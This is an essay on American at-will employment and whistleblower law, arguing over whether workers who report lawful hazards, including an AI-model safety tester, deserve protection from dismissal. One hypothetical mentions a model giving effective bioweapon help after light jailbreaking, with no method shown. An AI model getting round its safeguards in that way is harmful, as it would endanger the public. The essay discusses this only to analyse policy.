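# Employees as monitors of corporate hazards, and the case for employer discretion

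## What the law leaves unprotected when a hazard is lawful

Workers often learn of a danger in their employer's products or operations before regulators, customers or neighbours do. Whether American private-sector workers can report the danger and keep their jobs depends a good deal on whether anyone has broken a law. Those who report a crime usually have some legal protection against dismissal, but those who report a lawful hazard, meaning a serious danger to the public from conduct no law forbids, often have none.

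People have long disagreed about whether to change this part of employment law. Critics think the present rules keep information from people who need it. Defenders think employers should stay free to dismiss workers who disclose lawful business, and doubt that courts or agencies would review such decisions well. The dispute now extends to companies that build powerful AI models, a field that few laws regulate.

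### Dismissal at will, and its exceptions

At-will employment is the default American rule that either side may end a job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) gives the traditional formula that, without a written contract or a fixed term, an employer may dismiss a worker for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". The rule dates from the second half of the nineteenth century. It was justified on the grounds that workers were equally free to quit without a reason, and courts of the time assumed that the two sides bargained as equals. Montana has since passed a statute that requires just cause for dismissal (Frantz, *Market Ordering Versus Statutory Control of Termination Decisions*), but in most of the country a dismissed worker without a contract has to find an exception to the at-will rule.

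The exceptions that matter here concern retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment of a worker for disclosing something. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, gives an example in its guidance page *Retaliation*. A worker tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refuses to let her swap shifts, while still letting her colleagues do so. The refusal counts as an "adverse action" because it would deter a reasonable employee from raising a concern, and it is illegal if the employer refused because of the call.

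That last step works only because a statute protects employees who call OSHA about unsafe workplaces. Anti-retaliation statutes forbid punishing employees for "protected activity", which each statute defines differently. If no statute covers a report, punishing the person who made it is still retaliation in the ordinary sense, but it may be legal under the at-will rule.

Congress has protected whistleblowers piecemeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covered forty separate laws. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that OSHA enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of more than 20 laws. One of these protects people who report tax offences to the Internal Revenue Service, and another protects people who report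 securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told GAO that none of the laws OSHA enforces specifically protects the people who typically report to the FTC.

According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a worker may have 30 days to file a retaliation claim under one statute and three years under another. The office, which advises members of Congress on these laws, also points out that employees in the technology industry have no dedicated whistleblowing statute. They have to fit their case into a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

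States have their own statutes, and judges have added exceptions, of which Muhl describes three. Two concern dealings between the worker and the firm. As of October 2000, 38 states enforced implied promises of job security, and 11 read a duty of good faith into the employment relationship. The third, which 43 states recognised, bars dismissals that offend public policy, and it is the only one that takes account of people outside the contract.

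The reach of the public policy exception depends on what a court will accept as public policy. The exception began in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters union, which told him to lie to a legislative committee. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The court sided with him because the union had asked him to commit perjury, which was a crime. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court went further in *Palmateer v. International Harvester*. Ray Palmateer had given police information about possible crimes by a co-worker. No Illinois statute required or specifically permitted him to do so, but the court held that public policy favoured the exposure of crime.

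Two years later, Wisconsin's highest court declined to follow that decision. It held in *Brockmeyer v. Dun & Bradstreet* that a dismissed worker must point to a policy evident in existing law, and that praiseworthy conduct or some benefit to the public was not enough. It later accepted policies within the "spirit" of a provision as well as its letter, and policies in administrative rules. New York's highest court refused to create any exception, reasoning that legislators have better means than judges of finding out what the public wants.

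The court in *Palmateer* defined the sources of public policy more broadly than the court in *Brockmeyer* did, but Palmateer was still reporting a suspected crime. Neither he nor Petermann had to persuade a court that something lawful was dangerous enough to justify speaking out. Even for workers with more conventional claims, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describes the at-will presumption as strong and the exceptions as difficult to prove.

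### The illegality requirement

Many whistleblower laws have an illegality requirement, meaning that they protect a disclosure only if it concerns an actual or reasonably suspected breach of law. The most important example for AI is California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, because most companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have their headquarters in that state. The statute is otherwise strong, and protects both internal disclosure (reporting within the company) and external disclosure to a government agency. Protection is generally harder to find for external disclosure to the press or the public.

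The requirement that the reported conduct be illegal reflects the standard picture of a whistleblower, an employee who sees the employer commit a crime and tells the authorities. In that case, the public's interest in enforcing its laws is a good reason to override the employer's freedom to dismiss. Illegality is also a fairly convenient test, because a court need not decide whether the conduct is bad enough to forbid when a legislature has already done so.

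Some hazards are legal because lawmakers weighed them and chose to tolerate them, and others because no lawmaker has yet considered them. Whistleblower laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct treat both kinds alike. The second kind is likely to be common in a new industry. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, to illustrate how the law can lag behind technology. By the time courts had settled whether Napster's practices were legal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. Lower courts found those successors legal until the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005.

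AI staff have made the same complaint themselves. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

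A legislature can protect employees who warn about lawful hazards as well as those who report illegal conduct. Illinois protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and federal civil servants have similar protection. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* recommend that whistleblower laws cover such dangers alongside breaches of law. But the rules for most private-sector workers do not protect these warnings, or protect them only in particular industries.

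### The tester's case

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), presents a hypothetical case. A company's internal safety tests show that one of its models can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Getting that help takes only a little "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get round the model's safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government through the proper channels. Suppose also that the release breaks no law.

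The company already has the test results, and as far as the hypothetical goes, no manager has hidden them from anyone inside. The remaining question is whether the government should also be told. The tester wants to report the results confidentially to officials, not publish them or talk to a reporter. That is about as modest as external disclosure gets, and if the law should protect any warning about a lawful hazard, this one is a strong candidate.

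Yet the existing exceptions give the tester very little to rely on. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that technology workers may sometimes be able to use federal statutes such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which deals with safety at work, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which deals with securities. A model that could help a stranger make a pathogen does not obviously fall under either, unless the company has also misled its investors. California's general statute does not help the tester because a lawful hazard does not meet its illegality requirement.

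That leaves the public-policy exception. LawAI argues that whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety, but the cases Muhl describes are less encouraging. A judge following *Palmateer* might well find a public policy against helping people build biological weapons. A judge following *Brockmeyer* would ask which existing provision the dismissal violated, and a benefit to the public would not be enough. LawAI concedes that workers often struggle to predict the outcome, even with a lawyer's help, and the tester has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

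A tester who reports a lawful hazard could be sued as well as fired. Test results may be a trade secret, and federal law gives immunity for revealing one to an official in confidence, but again only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A broad nondisclosure agreement adds to the risk. Courts may refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but specialists who spoke to GAO said that employees may stay quiet because they don't know this.

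A real tester would probably be less sure than the hypothetical one that the release was lawful. Bullock and Arnold, who also write for LawAI, describe a related case in which a company releases a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks and publicly misrepresents its test results. They think an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but that beforehand it is "highly uncertain" whether the conduct is illegal. Under an illegality requirement, the worker bears the risk of that uncertainty.

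Since LawAI wrote, California has enacted an AI safety law with whistleblower protections, although late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending after an attempt in late September 2026 to hurry it through the Senate, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). These measures change what might happen to a tester in a given state. Whether the company ought to be free to dismiss the tester is a separate question, and people disagree about it for reasons that long predate AI.

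### Two positions

According to the information argument, workers know things that outsiders don't, and employers' power to dismiss them keeps that knowledge from people who need it. Bullock and Arnold apply this argument to AI: often only the people who helped build a model can recognise its risks, and fear of retaliation discourages them from coming forward. Governments could also learn about such risks through outside audits or compulsory testing before release, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. A ban on retaliation requires very little of a company, which doesn't have to change its product or delay a launch, only refrain from punishing the person who reported. The argument depends heavily on third-party effects, the gains and losses that fall on people outside the employment contract. For example, the people who would die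 in a biological attack had no say in the terms on which the company hired its tester.

Under the employer-autonomy argument, employers should stay free to dismiss workers who disclose lawful conduct. Part of the argument is a general defence of at-will employment, which the legal scholar Richard Epstein put forward in the 1980s and Frantz later developed in detail. If freedom to dismiss is worth more to the firm than job security is worth to the worker, the two will agree on at-will terms, and the worker will receive better pay in return. Outside review of dismissals undermines this bargain, because the firm must document its reasons and pay to defend them, and a judge or arbitrator who knows the business less well may still disagree about how serious the worker's conduct was. For disclosures in particular, proponents add that employees owe their employer loyalty, that a firm cannot function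 if its staff take internal disagreements to the authorities, and that one worker's alarm is weak evidence of danger. Frantz was arguing against a rule that would require just cause for every dismissal. A ban on punishing a narrow class of warnings is a much smaller intrusion, so his reasoning does not automatically apply to the tester.

The two sides part on four points, and the tester's case raises all of them.

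- Do workers know what others do not? The tester has seen results that no outsider has. That counts for less if officials could get the same results by requiring them from the company, or if the results mean little without context that only senior managers have.

- Does fear of dismissal keep workers silent? If most people in the tester's position would speak up regardless, a new protection adds little. It also adds little if they would stay silent regardless, out of friendship for colleagues, say, or worry about never working in the industry again.

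- Does disclosure betray or disrupt the firm? Even supporters of protection see some danger here. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and LawAI adds that publicity about a dangerous capability might help others to reproduce it. A confidential report to an agency avoids much of this, though perhaps not the damage to trust inside the company.

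- Can anyone rely on one worker's view of risk? The company looked at the same tests and decided to release the model. It may have put profit ahead of safety, or the tester may have misjudged how much the model would really help an attacker. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds favours a test of reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken reporter if a sensible person with the same facts could have believed the same. That is easier to apply to a suspected fraud than to a forecast about biological weapons, on which sensible people with the same facts may differ widely.

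## The case for workers as monitors

The information argument depends on the claim that workers know about hazards and fear dismissal. It also depends on the claims that outside monitors rely on what executives tell them and that managers stop or soften bad news on its way up.

Legal scholars developed most of the case for workers as monitors while thinking about fraud, bribery and other conduct that was already illegal. Some steps in the argument apply easily to lawful hazards, but others need some changes.

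### What workers see

Moberly (2006) quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* to show how early workers learn of hazards. Nader wrote in 1972 that employees are "among the first to know" about mercury dumped into waterways, badly designed cars and the undisclosed side effects of drugs and pesticides. He added that they are also the first to understand how a company could prevent such hazards, and very often the last to speak out.

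Nader's list is about harm, and he doesn't ask which items on it were illegal. His point about prevention matters because an agency that learns of a dangerous product still has to decide whether to forbid it, require a warning or leave it alone. That decision is much easier if someone can tell the agency that the engineers had a safer design and roughly what it would have cost.

Workers can be expected to know a great deal about large-scale fraud, Moberly explains, because it requires the help of junior and middle-ranking staff, including accountants who know what proper books look like. Lawful hazards also involve many workers, such as those who run the toxicity tests, answer the complaint line or keep replacing the part that fails. But while an accountant can compare a ledger with a standard, an engineer worried about a lawful product has no rule book. She sees the hazard first, but is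 less sure of what she is seeing because she has to rely on her own sense of what is dangerous.

Large companies also divide knowledge among their employees. The person who reads the complaints may never see the laboratory results or know what the sales staff have promised. So the claim that "workers know" is most likely to be true of people whose job is to test or measure the danger.

Companies now employ about as many compliance officers, auditors, lawyers and risk managers as there are police officers on patrol. In *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, Van Loo (2026) prefers to rely on what he calls core employees, such as pharmaceutical scientists, computer engineers and sales agents, for reasons of cost and legitimacy. Lawful hazards are another reason to rely on them. Compliance staff mainly check conduct against rules, so if no rule covers a danger, noticing it may be nobody's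 job in the compliance department, and a core employee such as a chemist may be the only person in a position to do so.

### What outsiders are told

The outside monitors Moberly lists are auditors, lawyers, government inspectors, and the board of directors, which oversees managers on the shareholders' behalf. Their distance from management makes them useful, since independent directors' livelihoods don't depend on this quarter's results and regulators answer to the public. But that distance also leaves them poorly informed. Outside directors give the firm a small part of their time, and some boards meet only a few times a year. All of these monitors rely largely on the information executives choose to give them, which Moberly describes as incomplete and self-serving even in good conditions.

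Officials say much the same about themselves. *Whistleblowers and Financial Innovation* (Skinner, 2016) quotes an official in the legal and compliance group of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the world's largest banks. He said it was "an impossible task" for his "group of 40" to understand every risk without the institutions' help. His group would therefore still depend on the banks it supervised.

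This step is probably stronger when the hazard is lawful. Much of what companies tell the government is in specific reports or filings that statutes require. Often, none of these covers a danger that lawmakers haven't considered, so executives can omit it without lying.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Executives may not have the full story either. In what is called blocking and filtering, managers stop or soften bad news before it reaches directors or regulators. The law professor John Coffee described the problem in 1977, after scandals in which American companies had bribed public officials. Corporate officers had hidden the bribes from their boards, and superiors had cut off subordinates who tried to raise the alarm.

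Coffee gave several causes, which Moberly reproduces. Subordinate officials felt they owed their loyalty to senior management, not to the board. They believed that directors cared only about hard numbers such as capital costs and rates of return. They also felt that "everybody knows anyway" and that the board would rather not have formal notice of ugly facts. Finally, what was good for the company was not always good for the career of the person holding the information.

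Warnings can be lost even when managers are conscientious. A manager who believes that the board wants figures will leave out a worry she can't quantify, and worries about untested dangers are usually hard to quantify. Small losses also add up. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each layer passes it on intact four times out of five, it arrives intact only about 41 percent of the time.

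Managers sometimes deliberately block employees' reports of wrongdoing. Moberly describes how a vice president for finance at the telecommunications company Global Crossing wrote to the chief ethics officer in August 2001, alleging that the company was using improper accounting techniques. The top executives never sent the letter to the board or the auditors. Enron's managers treated internal complaints similarly. Alan Westin, who edited the 1981 collection *Whistle-Blowing! Loyalty and Dissent in the Corporation*, had already deplored the damage that followed when managements refused to listen to employees' reports of illegal conduct.

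Moberly's remedy is to go round the managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the boards of public companies to set up a channel through which employees can reach independent directors on the audit committee. He thinks this does more than a bare ban on retaliation, because it gives workers a legitimate place to take bad news as well as some protection for bringing it. (He also concedes that the complaints could swamp the directors.)

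A hotline to the directors makes good sense for fraud, because directors have every reason to want to know that executives are falsifying the accounts. They have much less reason to act on a hazard that is lawful, profitable and dangerous only to other people. In the case of the AI tester, the board could presumably read the test results whenever it wanted, so the tester doesn't need a hotline to inform it. The evidence on blocking and filtering therefore supports internal channels rather well. It supports external disclosure only where insiders have failed to pass a warning on, or where directors have heard it and have no motive to respond.

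### Why silence is the safer choice

Estlund (1995), in *Free Speech and Due Process in the Workplace*, asks readers to imagine a country whose government may jail or banish people for any reason or none, without a hearing. The only exception is that it may not punish them for criticising it. A citizen who thinks it has done so may go to court and try to prove it. Estlund doubts that many citizens would criticise this government, and she says American at-will employees live under much the same system at work.

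Retaliation is hard to prove when an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone and so doesn't have to invent a convincing one. The worker has to show that her speech was the real motive, but the employer wrote the relevant documents and employs most of the witnesses. In *Wrongful Discharge Protections in an At-Will World*, Estlund (1996) argued that employment at will weakens the laws protecting workers, some more than others. She proposed a general rule requiring employers to show just cause for a dismissal at a fair hearing. That is a far bigger change than protecting a few kinds of warning, and she did not claim that the gain to free speech alone would justify it.

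Firing an employee who has already spoken out doesn't undo the damage, and a dismissal that looks unfair can hurt morale and put off good applicants. Estlund argues that the dismissal is partly aimed at the rest of the staff, because it removes a disruptive voice and shows colleagues what happens to people who speak. Many employers can discourage speech without firing anyone, by letting it be known that certain subjects are off limits and leaving employees to work out the rest. If the threat works well, the company hardly ever has to carry it out, so a firm with no retaliatory dismissals may have either tolerant managers or employees who are afraid to speak.

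Estlund was writing mainly about speech that the law claims to protect. A worker who warns of a lawful hazard may have no legal protection, in which case her employer can say openly that it fired her for going to the authorities. That makes it much clearer to her colleagues that they could be fired for doing the same.

All of these arguments are based on reasoning about incentives. Estlund calls her claims hypotheses because the evidence for them would consist of things employees never said.

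### Who pays for the silence

Workers who want job security can accept lower pay to get it, which is a good answer to most complaints about at-will employment. But this answer assumes that everyone affected by the terms of employment helped set them, and third parties did not. Schwab's *Wrongful Discharge Law and the Search for Third-Party Effects* (1996) is part of the literature on these effects in dismissal law.

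An argument from third-party effects doesn't depend on workers being poor or bargaining badly. An engineer with three job offers could sell her freedom to warn the public on excellent terms. The contract might be fair, well informed and profitable for both sides and still be bad for the people downwind of the plant.

Estlund describes the same problem from the worker's side. She calls employees' reports a public good in the economist's sense, meaning that the person who produces the benefit can't keep it to herself or charge others for it. A worker who makes a report gives up her time and may lose her job, while the benefit goes to thousands of people who will never hear of her. Workers acting out of ordinary self-interest will therefore make too few reports, even if nobody involved is wicked.

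The present law does little to correct this, and in places makes it worse. Van Loo observes that whistleblower protections are strongest for reports that help shareholders, such as reports of securities fraud or embezzlement, and weaker for employees who object to profitable pollution or the profitable manipulation of consumers. Labour law has a similar gap. The National Labor Relations Act, which governs union organising, protects most private-sector employees who act together over their own working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Estlund calls it the most sweeping protection of employee speech in the private sector, but notes that it leaves out much speech about matters that chiefly concern the public, such as public health.

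A company could solve part of the problem by itself. If customers worry that it silences its staff, it can promise not to retaliate against employees who speak up, and some customers may pay more for that reassurance. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company keeps its promise, and this approach does not help people who buy nothing from the company, since they cannot take their business elsewhere.

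### A worked example

Suppose an engineer finds that a floor sealant made by her company may damage the lungs of people who breathe its fumes in closed rooms. No rule forbids the sealant. The figures here are invented, and each unit can be read as $100,000. She puts the chance of serious damage at one in four and the total harm, if it occurs, at 100, so the expected harm is 25. If she tells the health agency, it will publish a warning that prevents the harm, and the company will lose 10. Speaking up would give her satisfaction worth 0.5. If the company fires her for it, she loses 2.

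| | Company | Outsiders | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She reports and keeps her job | −10 | +25 | +0.5 | +15.5 |
| She reports and loses her job | −10 | +25 | −1.5 | +13.5 |

If she expects to be fired, reporting leaves her 1.5 worse off than silence, so she stays silent and about 15 of net value is lost. If anything, the table overstates the social cost of reporting, because it counts her employer's entire loss of 10 as a loss to society. If some customers switch to a rival's safer sealant, the rival gains part of what her employer loses.

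Bargaining between the engineer and the company would not change her decision to stay silent. Her silence saves the company 10, and she loses only the 0.5 of satisfaction, so together they are 9.5 better off if she says nothing. The company could pay her a bonus of 1 to keep quiet, and both would be better off. Under at-will employment, the company gets her silence without paying the bonus. Defenders of at-will terms would say that her wages already include something for it, and perhaps they do, but the people with damaged lungs still get nothing.

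The outsiders don't outbid the company because they don't know there is anything to bid for, even though the warning is worth 25 to them and silence is worth only 10 to the company. The engineer can't easily sell them the secret, because she would have to reveal most of it to show that it was worth buying. Even if they heard of the offer, each of them would do best to let the others pay.

She will report if her expected loss from retaliation is below 0.5. Since she would lose 2 if dismissed, the chance of dismissal must be below one in four. A new law would therefore have to remove more than three-quarters of her expected loss, and one that removed only half would not change her decision. If a fairly generous statute halved the chance of dismissal and gave a fired worker an even chance of full compensation, her expected loss would fall to a quarter of 2, or exactly 0.5, and she would be indifferent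 between reporting and staying silent.

Actual remedies have often been much weaker than that. Estlund cites research that put the typical recovery in a wrongful-dismissal lawsuit at about half a year's salary. If the engineer earns $100,000 a year, that is 0.5 in the units of the example. Even if she were sure to win, dismissal would still cost her 1.5, three times what she is willing to bear. Federal employees have their own whistleblower statute, but only 3.4 percent of the 805 complaints their watchdog agency received between July 1989 and September 1991 led to any corrective action.

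Confidentiality may work better than compensation. Van Loo wants agencies to give employees more confidential ways to contact them. If the company has only a one-in-five chance of tracing the report to the engineer, her expected loss falls to 0.4 and she speaks up. But the protection depends on how many people could have been the source. If only three people saw the test results and the company fires one of them at random, each faces an expected loss of about 0.67, which is too high for her to speak up. Confidentiality therefore protects specialists in small teams least, although they often have the most to report.

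A reward could also persuade the engineer to speak. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, pays cash for original information that leads to a successful enforcement action. A payment over 1.5 would be enough even if she were certain to lose her job. Anti-retaliation law also cannot prevent some of the losses that come from speaking. If 0.6 of her loss comes from friends who stop calling and firms that quietly decline to interview her, a ban on dismissal cannot bring the total below 0.5.

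By the same arithmetic, silence is sometimes better. Suppose the engineer keeps her job, but the true chance of lung damage is 5 percent rather than 25. Her report then averts an expected harm of 5 at a cost to the company of 10, so everyone together would have been better off if she had said nothing. Reporting breaks even when the chance is about 9.5 percent. Both she and the agency might well be unable to tell a 5 percent chance from a 25 percent one.

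A law also protects more than one worker, so it may bring out mistaken warnings as well as sound ones. If there are two mistaken warnings for every sound one, and each mistaken warning costs a company 10 and averts nothing, their combined cost of 20 exceeds the gain of 15.5. If officials can quietly check and drop a mistaken warning at a cost of 1, it would take more than fifteen mistaken warnings for every sound one to cancel that gain. Whether protection is worthwhile may therefore depend more on who receives the warnings, and what they do before acting, than on how often workers are right.

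### Products ahead of the law

The health agency in the example knows what a floor sealant is, but with a new kind of product, a regulator may have little idea what to ask. Skinner makes this argument about finance. In 2012 a group of traders at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that let traders bet on whether borrowers will repay. They had expanded their portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of that year. Investigators later found that the traders had hidden the growing losses from regulators by manipulating the bank's own models for valuing risk. An outside official would have needed to understand the models about as well as the traders did to detect the manipulation.

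Skinner thinks the gap between what insiders and regulators know will widen. It grows faster when products change quickly. Regulators are short of staff, current information and up-to-date expertise, and financial business keeps moving into areas they don't supervise at all.

Skinner writes about misconduct, which is also what the SEC's rewards are meant to expose. A warning about a product that breaks no law normally leads to no enforcement action, so it earns nothing. But her reasoning about expertise doesn't depend on illegality. If regulators know too little about a new product to spot a breach of the existing rules, they presumably know too little to judge whether it needs new ones. She cites a Senate committee report on the 2008 financial crisis, which said that gaps in regulation had let risky products "flourish outside the view" of the officials in charge.

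The information argument fits lawful hazards best when the question is what the law should be. Estlund notes, almost in passing, that what employees say about a company can help the public decide whether it wants more regulation, less, or a different kind. On that view, a report about lawful conduct gives lawmakers evidence. This answers the objection that lawmakers have already decided the matter, at least where they never had the facts.

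*A Public Calling for Private Employees* adds that Congress is too divided, and too open to industry lobbying, to pass all the regulation that society needs. If so, the lawfulness of a hazard is weak evidence that anyone has judged it acceptable. The article is mostly about getting companies to obey existing law and mentions only in passing that employees might push them to do better than the legal minimum.

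The authorities can usually act on a worker's report of a crime, but an agency may have no power to act on her report of a lawful hazard, and a Congress too divided to regulate in general will be too divided to regulate that hazard. Her report might still help by prompting a public warning, embarrassing the company or leading to a new rule some years later. But the figure of 25 in the sealant example assumed that disclosure would prevent the harm completely. If the agency can only file the report, the right figure might be 5, or zero. The information argument for lawful hazards therefore depends on who would receive the warning and what they could do with it.

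### How much do workers have to know?

Outsiders can discover some hazards without a worker's help. Pollution can show up in a river, defective cars crash, and an agency can demand test results if it knows that they exist. Supporters of protection sometimes claim more than they need. Bucy (2002), in *Information as a Commodity in the Regulatory World*, says that insiders can supply information about wrongdoing that "cannot be found elsewhere". That may well be right about a carefully hidden fraud, but it is too strong as a general statement about hazards.

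The weak claim is that workers tell outsiders something they would not otherwise find out, or tell them sooner. Most of the literature makes this claim. Nader said that employees were *among* the first to know, and Moberly says that their knowledge is more complete than outside monitors'. Earlier warning alone can matter a lot. If outsiders would otherwise discover the sealant's danger only after a year of hospital admissions, the engineer's report could prevent those admissions.

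The case for protection needs only the weak claim, but what workers add must be large enough to outweigh the harm their reports do. In the sealant example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the agency would have discovered the danger in time without the engineer. Her report then averts an expected harm of 5 instead of 25. If the company's loss of 10 comes from the warning itself, the company would probably have suffered it anyway, so her report adds only 2 to the expected loss and still does more good than harm. But if the whole loss comes from the way the news got out, for example because formulas leaked or colleagues stopped trusting each other, her report causes a loss of 10 to avert an expected harm of 5.

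The argument can therefore succeed even if the strong claim is false, provided that disclosure does little damage. Where disclosure is damaging, supporters have to show that outsiders would probably not have learned of the hazard in time by other means. For the AI tester, the weak claim is enough if officials would otherwise hear nothing before the model's release. If a law required the company to hand over its test results before release, the tester could add only what the results left out.

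## The case for leaving dismissal to the employer

A defender of employer discretion can accept much of the argument so far. The engineer may know something about the sealant that the health agency does not, and fear of losing her job may keep her quiet. Limiting her employer's power to fire her could still be a mistake if the limit makes companies harder to run and if outsiders would judge the dispute less well than the company did.

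Richard Epstein's *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984) defends employer discretion by appealing to freedom of contract, each side's right to leave, the harm that a bad reputation does to an abusive employer, and the cost of having courts review dismissals. Reynolds and Reynolds (1995), in *State Court Restrictions on the Employment-at-Will Doctrine*, made similar arguments after state courts had spent 15 years adding exceptions to the at-will rule. Both works are about dismissal in general. Some of their arguments also apply to a worker who warns about a lawful hazard, but others are much weaker in that case.

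### Freedom on both sides

Epstein, whom Reynolds and Reynolds quote, thought that people "competent enough to marry, vote, and pray" could look after themselves in everyday business. Most Americans outside unions and government work at will, and he saw no reason for the law to treat as corrupt an arrangement that so many people accept. Workers may also quit for a good reason, a bad one or none, and hardly anyone proposes to make them justify it. Reynolds and Reynolds find it odd to demand reasons only from employers.

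They also think that because either side can leave an at-will contract, each has to keep the other reasonably content. If a contract instead fixes a worker's pay for several years whatever she does, she gains little by working hard, while her employer, who owes the wages anyway, gains by pressing her to do more. An at-will employer who fires a productive worker on a whim has to replace her, and Reynolds and Reynolds counted some 5 million other firms that might hire her.

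An example shows why a defender of employer discretion would let workers and employers agree on the terms of dismissal themselves. Suppose that security against dismissal is worth $1,000 a year to a worker and costs her employer $3,000. If the employer instead offers an at-will job with $2,000 more in pay, each is $1,000 a year better off than with the secure job. A law requiring security would prevent that gain. If the figures were reversed, the employer could profitably offer security in return for lower pay, without any law.

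These checks work best against an employer who acts on a whim, but the sealant company has a sound commercial reason to fire the engineer. Concern for its reputation may restrain it a little, but the engineer's own reputation can also hurt her. Having 5 million firms in the market is little help to a specialist whose skills only a handful of them need, particularly if those few have heard that she went to the authorities.

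Reynolds and Reynolds say that workers' behaviour proves they don't want to trade wages for protection against dismissal. That follows only if workers know what protection they have. Boles, Eisenstadt and Pacella, in *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era*, observe that ordinary workers often cannot tell whether they are reporting a breach of the law or only of a company rule, although the difference may decide whether the law protects them. A worker who wrongly believes she is protected will not ask for extra pay to compensate for the risk. Even a well-informed applicant may hesitate to ask at a job interview what happens if she reports the company, because she would sound as if she expects to do so.

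The defenders' own reasoning raises a further difficulty. Reynolds and Reynolds accept that a court may fill in a missing contract term when the event is rare and bargaining over it in advance would cost too much. They say ordinary dismissal fails this test because it is common and easy to discuss. Dismissal for warning about a lawful hazard is presumably much rarer, so it might pass. But the court would then have to supply the term the parties would have chosen. In the sealant example, the engineer and her employer were jointly better off if she said nothing, so the court would have to supply a term that favored her silence.

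A critic of the bargain therefore has to show that it harms third parties. Reynolds and Reynolds claim that advocates of intervention have never documented harms large enough to justify it. The lack of documentation is fairly weak evidence that nothing was lost, since warnings that nobody gave would leave little record. Supporters of protection still have to argue for the size of the loss rather than assume it.

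### Who decides which lawful risks to run

Defenders of managerial authority also make an argument that does not depend on how freely workers bargain. Every car, drug and floor sealant carries some risk, and someone has to decide when it is safe enough to sell. In a company, managers make that decision for the owners, who lose money when customers leave or injured people sue. The engineer sees the risk to people's lungs, but her managers also have to consider the price of a safer formula, what rival sealants contain and what customers would use instead. If she can take every dispute she loses to an outside agency and keep her job, the company has a second decision-maker who doesn't bear the losses from mistakes.

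This argument applies even if she is right about the danger. She and her managers could agree that the chance of lung damage is one in four and still disagree about whether to sell. A defender will say that if lawmakers have left that choice to the company, she has no more right to make it than any other employee.

But an employee who reports the sealant is not deciding whether the company sells it. The company can go on selling it until customers refuse to buy it or someone with legal authority intervenes. Her report reveals the risk, and a right to decide which risks to run does not obviously include a right to keep them secret from the people exposed. Defenders of employer discretion can answer that an official warning may end a product's sales as surely as a ban. That is a reasonable worry about publicity, but it applies less to a confidential report to an agency that investigates before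 it says anything publicly.

The owners also answer only partly for the result, because shareholders can generally lose no more than they have invested. That may be enough to make them careful about a sealant. If the AI tester is right about the biological-weapons results, the losses from an attack could be many times what the company is worth, and its owners would bear only a small part of them.

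The owners also don't always make the decision. The manager who fires a worker may be the one whose judgment she questioned, and he may never have told the owners about the risk. In that case, the owners' authority is a poor reason to let him punish her. This reply doesn't help the tester, however, if the company's leaders read the results and chose to release the model understanding the risk.

Reynolds and Reynolds raise a different question, which is who should pay. They are troubled even by the ban on firing workers for absence on jury duty. Everyone benefits from jury service, but the juror and the firm's owners bear the cost, so the ban is a kind of tax on whoever happens to employ her. A defender of employer discretion could say the same about the sealant, since the public gets the warning and the company has to keep paying someone it no longer trusts.

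The comparison with jury service is weak if the hazard is real, because the company made the sealant, whereas a juror's employer did nothing to bring about the trial. But it fits mistaken warnings fairly well, because a company with a safe product then bears much of the cost of a system meant to inform everyone else. That complaint seems fair to me, and it supports having taxpayers share the cost, for instance by using public funds to compensate employees dismissed for reporting hazards. It doesn't show that the employee should bear the whole loss.

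### Whether courts can review dismissals well

In *Bad Data, Bad Economics, and Bad Policy*, Morriss (1996) doubts that judges should make employment policy. He argues that the judiciary has less capacity to collect and analyse data, less control over its own agenda and less accountability to voters than any other branch of government. He wants employers and employees to work out arrangements that suit their own industries. He admits that some employers would "undoubtedly do bad things" under such a system, but believes that nobody can protect every employee without imposing significant costs on other workers and on society.

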